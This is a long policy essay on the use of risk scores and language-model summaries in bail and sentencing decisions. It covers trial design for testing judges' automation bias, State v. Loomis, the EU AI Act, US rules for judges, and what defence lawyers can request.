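The missing experiment could use one realistic case file. Researchers would randomly assign each judge to receive the file alone, the file with a risk score, the file with a language model's summary, or the file with both. In each group, half of the judges would read a statement by the defendant in African American English (AAE), and the other half would read the same statement in Standardized American English (SAE).

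The file needs to describe a close case. If 95% of judges would detain the defendant without seeing a summary, no summary can raise the detention rate by much. A pilot study can identify a file on which about 40% of judges choose detention.

The tool the court plans to use should summarize each version of the file separately, because dialect may affect the tool's summary before the judge reads it. To separate this effect from dialect's direct effect on the judge, the researchers could give some judges the African American English file with the summary that the tool wrote from the Standard American English file. Giving another group of judges a summary written by a court clerk would show whether any effect comes from the model or from having a summary at all.

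Each judge first decides whether to release the defendant and chooses a sentence to impose if the defendant is convicted. The judge then rates from 0 to 100 how dangerous the defendant is and how credible the statement is. The ratings come second because thinking about danger might itself make a judge harsher. Finally, the judge lists from memory the facts that mattered. If judges who read the summary forget that Cole was in hospital on the day of his missed hearing, the researchers have learned how the text influences judges, in addition to whether it does.

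Overrides are harder to measure because judges who don't see a recommendation can't override it. Researchers can instead compare how often judges' decisions match the recommendation when they see it and when they don't, as in the Dane County analysis.

To test for automation bias, the researchers can give some judges a summary with a planted error, such as an alibi left out, and record whether those judges open the full file and find the error.

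### How many judges the trial needs

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in detention from 40% to 50%. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The standard formula for the number of participants per arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. With p₁ = 0.40 and p₂ = 0.50,

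n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 385

Four arms would need 1,540 judges. The number grows if the researchers ask more of the data.

| Question | Judges per arm |
|---|---|
| Does a summary raise detention from 40% to 50%? | 385 |
| The same, allowing for three comparisons with the file-only arm | 513 |
| Does a summary widen the gap between AAE and SAE speakers by 10 points? | About 1,540 |

The last question is probably the most important for fairness, but it needs four times as many judges because answering it means comparing two gaps, each based on only half of the judges in an arm. If a trial with 385 judges per arm finds no widening, there could still be a serious one.

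The Pakistani trial had 1,559 participants, so recruiting 1,540 judges is possible, but that was about half of the country's trial judges. A trial in a smaller court system could give each judge several files and keep the judge in the same arm throughout. Decisions by the same judge tend to be alike, so an additional file adds less information than an additional judge. If the correlation between a judge's decisions is 0.2 and each judge reads eight files, the required number of decisions rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4. Each arm then needs 385 × 2.4 / 8, or about 116 judges. Using several files also makes the result depend less on the details of any one file.

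Researchers should register the main outcome and the analysis plan before anyone takes part. KIberblick notes that the researchers in the Anthropic experiment registered their plan after the first 17 participants had started.

### When one case affects the next

An experiment on invented case files measures how judges first react to a model's text. A court has to run an experiment on real cases to find out what happens after months of use. In that experiment, a judge's experience with one defendant can affect the decision about another, but the usual analysis assumes that it doesn't.

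*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* sets out three ways in which it might. In the **treatment exposure** model, judges follow a tool more if they see its output often. The chance that a judge follows it in the next case is

J = b + f(s)

where b is the judge's starting tendency to follow it, s is the share of earlier cases in which the output appeared, and f increases with s. In the **capacity constraint** model, judges become less responsive as the tool labels more people high risk, perhaps because they can detain only so many. In the **low trust** model, they become less responsive after seeing it make mistakes.

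These effects could make a trial badly misleading. Suppose judges ignore a tool until it appears in more than 60% of their cases, then follow it every time. A trial that shows the output in half of all cases, as the Dane County trial did, would find no effect. If the court then used the tool in every case, judges would start following it.

A court can also test whether judges react differently to the model's text depending on how often they see it. It might randomly assign some judges never to see the text, some to see it in half of their cases and some to see it in all of them. If judges who see it in half of their cases react differently from those who always see it, the frequency of exposure matters. This test requires many judges, so a small court may have to combine its data with data from other courts.

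### Does it help if the judge decides first?

The simplest safeguard is to have judges read the file and record a provisional decision before they see the tool's output. The output then can't anchor that first decision, and the court has a record of each decision the output changed.

This may matter less for numbers than the dice experiment suggests. Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton (2021) asked lay people to predict rearrests with the help of a risk tool and found that they did not anchor on its predictions. But participants judged most cases in under ten seconds, so the result is weak evidence about how a judge would use a score.

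In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgements, including Fogliato's rearrest predictions. People mostly stuck to their first answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs and was right, they adopted it only 34% of the time.

The analysts in the Anthropic experiment were much easier to influence. One possible reason is that their agent argued for its conclusion, while the AI in Berger and colleagues' main comparison gave only an answer, sometimes with a probability. If so, recording a decision first would protect judges better against a score than against a well-written analysis. The tasks and the people also differed, so a trial would have to test this directly.

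### Combining independent judgements

Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI each assess the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's advice breaks the tie. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

The gain comes from the cases where the person and the AI disagree. The table applies Berger and colleagues' average rates to 100 cases. In 34 of them, the person and the AI disagree at first.

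| Who is right at first | Cases | Correct if the person sees the advice | Correct if a second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| The person | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Total | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 |

People who saw the AI's advice were good at rejecting it when it was wrong, but they also rejected most of it when it was right. The second person sided with the AI more often in both situations. At these rates, using the second person produces more correct decisions only if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements.

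This matters for courts because risk tools are less accurate than most of the AI systems in those datasets, which were right 77% of the time overall. If a tool and a judge are equally accurate at a yes-or-no prediction, each is right in half of their disagreements, so the advantage of a tie-breaker almost disappears. COMPAS was about as accurate as untrained people.

The method also needs a second judge in 22% to 49% of cases in the ten datasets. Even when the judge and the tool agree, the decision may be a bad one, because both may have relied on the same mistaken criminal record. The method suits tools that predict risk rather than tools that write text, because a court can combine two risk estimates but can't combine a judge's decision with a summary.

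### Showing uncertainty and removing character descriptions

Tools often present a single figure or a confidently worded paragraph when the evidence supports neither. A court could use its own records to show how often people with similar scores were rearrested, with a margin of error, and state the result both ways, as in "about 25 in 100 were arrested again and 75 were not". The court should not rely on the model's stated confidence, which was a poor guide to accuracy in the simulated trials described earlier.

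When the tool writes a summary, it could mark which statements come from a single witness and link each one to its page in the file. Links help only if judges follow them, so the study should count how often they do. An explanation is not a reliable safeguard. Berger and colleagues report that dermatologists were no more accurate when the AI's advice came with an explanation than when they had the advice alone.

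Another option is to remove words that judge character. "Cole was evasive" becomes "Cole did not answer two questions about where he had been", and the judge can decide what that means. This would also remove some of the wording through which a model's response to dialect could influence the judge. However, some character judgments may be relevant, such as a psychologist's finding that a defendant is impulsive. In that case the summary should quote the psychologist by name.

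Researchers can cheaply test how a model's text changes a judge's view by giving judges the same summary with and without the words about the defendant's character, then comparing how dangerous they rate the defendant. The paper on the Anthropic experiment suggests also testing a version in which the AI gives the strongest case for both sides.

### What to log after adoption

The previous section covered the record of recommendations, decisions and overrides. A tool that writes text needs a fuller log:

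- the exact prompt, the model version and every draft, including any that staff discarded
- the task, such as summarising, research or drafting a ruling
- when the judge opened the output and when they opened the file
- the judge's provisional decision, if the court requires one
- any error that a lawyer or clerk later found in the text

The court should also compare the judge's written reasons with the tool's text. Some overlap is inevitable because both describe the same facts. The court can measure this overlap by having the tool write a summary in every case but withholding it from the judge in a random share of them. If the tool's descriptions of character appear in 8% of rulings when the judge hasn't seen the summary and 30% when the judge has, the text is influencing how judges describe people. This comparison is better evidence than a survey, given how few analysts mentioned their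 agent.

### Results that should stop use

Before adopting a tool, the court should decide which results would lead it to suspend or stop using the tool. If it waits until the results arrive, people who have come to depend on the tool will be judging whether a problem is serious enough to justify either step.

A court should suspend the tool at once if a decisive fact, such as an alibi, was missing from a summary that a judge relied on. It should then check the tool's other summaries for the same fault. A change of model version also justifies stopping at once, since earlier tests may not apply to the new version.

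Other problems show up only across many cases. The court should stop using the tool if it widens the gap in detention between AAE and SAE speakers with similar files, or if it raises detention without reducing missed hearings or arrests. It should also stop if judges too often miss errors planted in training files, which are the only files where errors should be planted. The acceptable miss rate depends on how often the tool makes such errors. If 2% of summaries omit a decisive fact and judges miss half of the omissions, 1 decision in 100 rests on an account that lacks a decisive fact.

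Checking more often makes a false alarm more likely. If a court tests each month's cases separately at the 5% level, a harmless tool has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year (1 − 0.95¹²). A threshold of about 0.4% for each test lowers that chance to 5%, but makes real harm harder to detect in a single month. The court should therefore also test the accumulated data, using a method designed for repeated checks.

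## What the law requires and what the defence can challenge

Most of the checks described so far are optional for courts. If a court skips them, the defendant has to rely on legal rights, most of which predate language models. The leading American case is about COMPAS, and both sides will probably cite it when a judge uses a language model.

### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that put Loomis at high risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited the scores when ruling out probation, as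 well as the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision. The sentences totalled six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that the judge's use of the risk scores violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal procedure. Northpointe kept its formula secret, so he could not check that the judge had accurate information. He also argued that his sentence was not an individual one because the scores described groups, and he objected that the tool took sex into account. All seven justices of the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

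The court reasoned that Loomis could at least check the inputs to COMPAS, despite the secrecy. The report listed 21 questions and answers, including one recording 12 previous arrests, and he could dispute any that were wrong. The court defended the use of sex on the grounds that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored the difference would misclassify both groups.

The court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely in the community, and judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. But the court allowed judges to use scores to divert low-risk people from prison, so a defendant can still go to prison because a high score removed that option.

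Every pre-sentence report with COMPAS scores must now state these limits and give five warnings:

- The developer has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
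- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- The developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, a distinction that is hard to enforce. The trial judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without the scores, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The judge may well be right, but a sincere denial of influence is weak evidence, because few of the analysts in the Anthropic experiment mentioned the AI agent whose arguments they had repeated.

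### Why a warning is not enough

The main objection to the ruling is that its warnings alert the judge that the method is secret but give the defendant no way to test it. If COMPAS gave far too much weight to old arrests, Loomis could confirm that the number of arrests was correct but could not discover the faulty weight. The warnings also don't specify how much to discount a score. A judge who reads that "some studies have raised questions" could justify ignoring the score or barely adjusting it.

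Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet the court refused to let Northpointe file a brief. Abrahamson would have required trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. An appeal court could then review that discussion, although trial judges could only discuss weaknesses that had been disclosed.

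Outsiders can test a secret formula by comparing its scores with later arrests, as ProPublica did, which is a point in the Loomis ruling's favour. But ProPublica needed thousands of cases to do this, and a defendant has only their own. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

### How the reasoning applies to a language model

Several of the facts that reassured the Wisconsin court may be missing when a judge uses a language model.

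| In Loomis's case | With an undisclosed language model |
|---|---|
| The defendant could check 21 listed answers | The input may be hundreds of pages and a hidden prompt |
| The judge and the defendant had the same report | The judge may read a memo that the defence never sees |
| Some other states had validated COMPAS | Tests of one version may not apply to the next |
| The score was one factor among several | A summary can affect how the judge sees every factor |

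The defence has its best argument when a judge reads an AI summary of the defendant's life that was not disclosed to the defence. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence based partly on a confidential report because the defendant had had no chance to deny or explain the information in it. The Wisconsin court distinguished Loomis's case because Loomis had seen the scores. An undisclosed AI summary is much closer to the report in *Gardner*.

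A court could reply that the summary is like a law clerk's memo, which judges normally keep private. That argument is reasonable for legal research but less convincing when the memo makes factual claims about the defendant, because the defendant may be the only person who knows the claims are wrong.

Secrecy is also a different problem with a language model. A company like Learned Hand, which builds on other companies' models, may not have the weights to disclose. Even if a lawyer had the weights, they wouldn't show why the model classified someone as dangerous. The defence would learn more by running the model on altered files to see whether its output changes.

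On appeal in Wisconsin, a defendant who claims that a judge relied on an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Proving this is close to impossible without notice that the judge used a tool and a record of its output. The state's rules of evidence also don't apply at sentencing, so the court never considered Loomis's argument that COMPAS would fail the test for expert evidence at trial.

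### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and classifies others as high-risk, meaning they are legal only if providers and users meet a list of duties.

*Article 5*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, bans selling or using an AI system that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not cover systems that help people assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crime. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

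The word "solely" makes the ban narrow. A tool that predicts crime from age, address and a personality questionnaire could fall within it, but one that also uses a verified record of convictions probably would not. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, explains that risk assessments outside the ban are high-risk systems under the Act's law enforcement list.

The EU AI Act's high-risk list for courts covers AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyses the facts and submissions and drafts the reasoning of a judgment. Such drafting is therefore high-risk even when a judge signs the result. DATUREX's *Recital 61*, which reproduces the Act's explanation, cites possible bias, errors and opacity as the reasons. Purely administrative tasks, such as removing names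 from published rulings, are not high-risk.

Transcription and summarising are harder to classify. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, unless they profile people. A vendor could argue that a summary is preparatory, but one that evaluates how reliable or aggressive a defendant is could well count as profiling.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since most of the estate agents who anchored on listing prices denied doing so. A provider might also try to meet the duty with an on-screen warning, which would have the same weakness as the Wisconsin warnings.

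None of the high-risk duties apply yet. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* explains that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply to the systems described here from 2 December 2027. Until then, a European court can use a tool that drafts rulings without meeting these duties, though the defendant still has the right to a fair trial.

### Rules for judges in the United States and Britain

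House Bill 1642, a 2025 Virginia law, covers AI recommendations in bail, prosecution, sentencing and parole. A human must make each decision, and the defence may raise any objection to the recommendation that existing law permits. The bill helps most when the defence knows about the recommendation, and it creates no new right to see the prompt or the test results.

California's Judicial Council requires courts to adopt a policy before using generative AI. According to CalMatters, the policies in Los Angeles and Riverside require disclosure only when AI wrote an entire document. A judge who rewrites one paragraph of an AI draft would apparently not have to disclose the use of AI. Neither court would say whether the parties know about the pilots, so defendants there can't assume they would be told about a tool if the pilots reached criminal cases.

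In New York, State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced a bill in November 2026 that would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use fabricated legal authority, such as a case that doesn't exist. Using AI would not be misconduct in itself, according to the Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026). The Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) reports that Hinchey plans to push for the bill in the 2027 session. The state's courts already require staff to complete training and use only approved AI tools.

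The bill addresses a real problem, but because it targets fabricated legal authorities, it would miss some of the errors most likely to hurt a defendant. It would not cover an invented allegation or a summary that omits an alibi. Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued an AI-assisted order that attributed allegations to a complaint that didn't contain them.

In England and Wales, guidance for judges, updated in October 2025, makes them personally responsible for anything issued in their name. It says AI can help with summarising but advises against using it for legal research or analysis. It does not generally require judges to disclose their preparatory work, so a defendant there may not learn that the judge used an AI summary either.

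### What the defence should ask for

A lawyer who finds out that a judge or probation officer used a language model should ask for the following.

| Request | What it allows the defence to check |
|---|---|
| Every output the judge saw | Whether it contains a claim that the defence never had a chance to answer |
| The full prompt, including hidden instructions | Whether it favours one side or asks about an outcome the judge may not consider |
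| The model version and settings | Whether the vendor's test results apply |
| The input file | Whether it contains errors or lacks a document |
| About 20 repeated runs on the same file | Whether the result was partly luck |
| Error rates by group and dialect tests | Whether the tool makes more mistakes about people like the defendant |
| The source audio and raw transcript | Whether the defendant said the quoted words |

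Suppose the tool rated a defendant high risk and is then run 20 more times on the same file. If 11 of those runs also rate the defendant high risk, the lawyer can argue that the label was close to a coin toss. If all 20 do, the lawyer should look instead for an error in the input or a weakness in the tool's validation.

A bail hearing may last only minutes, so defence lawyers should first compare the tool's output with the case file, because they can point out a factual error on the spot. Tests of the tool's error rates have to be done before the hearing, but a public defender's office could run them once and use the results in every case until the version changes.

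Version changes can also make an old decision impossible to check, because nobody can rerun a model that the vendor retired before the appeal. The court could avoid this by using an open model and keeping a copy, or by requiring the vendor to preserve old versions. The prompt should be easier to obtain than COMPAS's weights, because it is often written in plain English and a judge can have it released to a defence expert under a confidentiality order.

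### Language models working for defendants

Defendants can use language models too. California's Racial Justice Act of 2020 lets them challenge a conviction or sentence with statistics on how the county treats similar cases. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), they would otherwise have to prove intentional discrimination in their own case. But statistical claims need data and expertise that many defendants can't afford. A state committee found only three such claims that a trial court had decided on the merits after an evidentiary hearing.

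*Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (Komarla, 2026) describes Redo.io, a free platform that uses 95,000 California prison records. A lawyer might select robberies in Contra Costa County and ask whether Black defendants received longer sentences for using a firearm than white defendants did. Ordinary software does the calculations, because language models often get statistics wrong. GPT-5-mini then writes a report explaining the results.

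On a scale from 0 to 1, human reviewers gave 30 of these reports an average score of 0.76, and GPT-5-mini gave them 0.71. The reports never attributed a disparity to a racial group's supposed criminality. They were weakest at explaining what the sample size meant for the results, where human reviewers gave them about 0.6 and GPT-5-mini about 0.5.

A misreported statistic or a small sample could defeat a claim of racial disparity in sentencing. Suppose that in one county, 40 of 100 Black defendants and 25 of 100 white defendants receive a longer sentence for using a gun. Black defendants are 40/25 = 1.6 times as likely to receive one, while the odds ratio is (40 × 75) / (60 × 25) = 2. A report that describes the odds ratio as "twice as likely" is wrong, and a prosecutor could use the mistake to discredit the rest of the report. The chi-square statistic is 5.1, above the 3.84 needed for significance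 at the 5% level. If the same percentages came from 20 people in each group, the statistic would be only 1.0, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

Komarla founded Redo.io, and the study did not test the reports in court. The records also leave out people who weren't sent to prison, so they can't show whether Black defendants were more likely to be sent there. Better writing won't fix problems like this. In two of the three claims that reached the merits, the courts rejected the expert's method and faulted the defence for not giving examples of people charged differently for similar conduct. The platform seems useful for a first draft that a statistician then checks.

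The Act might also help a defendant challenge a court's own AI tool. A claim based on unequal sentences in a county doesn't require proof of anyone's intent, so the defendant might not need access to the model. This argument appears to be untested.

### Applying a framework to a proposed bail tool

*Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (March 2026), by the Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy organisation, sets out a procedure agencies can use to decide whether to adopt a tool. For example, a county could use it when considering a language model that would read the police report and criminal record of everyone arrested overnight, then give the bail judge a one-page summary and a low, medium or high risk rating for each person.

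The county first defines the problem and considers other solutions. If judges lack time to read files, another clerk or an actuarial instrument might help more. The county then answers six screening questions, and a "yes" to any of them rules the tool out unless the county can fix the fault it identifies. One question is whether the tool impairs a person's right to contest a pending decision. It would if only the judge saw the summary, so the county would have to give the defence the summary in time to respond.

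The appendices to the Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) set out five questions about a tool's complexity. For a language model, the answers are that nobody can trace each step of its reasoning, its answers may vary between runs, it reads free text, the county can't fully validate it before using it, and its logic stays fixed only if the county prevents automatic updates. The tool therefore needs independent testing and continued checks after adoption.

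The last step compares risk with opportunity. The risk is substantial because the tool influences pretrial release. The opportunity counts as substantial only if there is evidence from pilots or independent research that the tool improves on current practice, and no published trial shows that such summaries improve bail decisions. The tool therefore falls in the category "generally avoid".

The county could gather that evidence by testing the tool on closed cases. If the results were good, it could proceed to "careful implementation", which requires a pilot of at least six months, independent validation, complete records of use and a procedure for challenging decisions. The contract should require notice of every change and new validation after updates, and give the county the right to refuse updates that alter the risk. The county would reassess the tool every year and after any major update.

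The procedure is sensible, but it is voluntary, and the agency that wants the tool answers the questions itself. The framework also doesn't set numerical limits, such as how large a gap in error rates is acceptable. *Critical Case Studies* (Roberts, 2026) introduces three worked examples that the Council released in September. They cover police reports, public defenders and prison classification, but not tools used by judges. The most useful detail for defence lawyers may be the Council's advice to treat the memo recording the assessment as a public record. Lawyers can request the memo and, if there isn't one, ask the court to explain why.

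### Should some uses be barred?

Shlomo Klapper, Learned Hand's founder, argues that people can test the company's tool for bias but can't test a judge, though he doesn't claim that the tool is free of bias. A ban would also prevent courts from using a tool that turned out to be better than a rushed clerk, and it might push people towards tools that nobody has checked. More than 60% of the federal judges who answered a Northwestern University survey had already used at least one AI tool in their work, according to the Queens Daily Eagle.

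Lawyers on both sides of criminal cases are wary of relying on human review. Los Angeles County's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, told CalMatters that AI is better suited to routine tasks than to analysing a case. Elizabeth Lashley-Haynes, a deputy public defender, said it would be close to unethical for a judge to use the tool to review Racial Justice Act petitions. One judge feared that colleagues would get stuck on the tool's first analysis, and the research on anchoring supports that concern.

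The law should require disclosure of every use of a language model that affects a defendant, because nobody can challenge a tool they don't know about. Disclosure and review are enough when someone can check the output before it does harm. A lawyer can look up a citation or compare a transcript with the recording, but nobody can check a risk estimate for one defendant that way. Evidence that the estimate is reliable therefore has to come beforehand, from many other cases. Without that evidence, the court should withhold the estimate from the judge rather than present it with a warning.

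Two Los Angeles judges told colleagues that the tool could one day draft tentative decisions on whether prisoners' Racial Justice Act petitions should go forward. The court says it has no plans to do this, though its contract permits it. Many prisoners file these petitions themselves, and the court appoints a lawyer only if the petition passes an early review. If an AI draft recommends denial at that stage, disclosure would do little good, because the prisoner would have no lawyer, expert or access to the model. Courts should bar this use at least until the prisoner has a lawyer.
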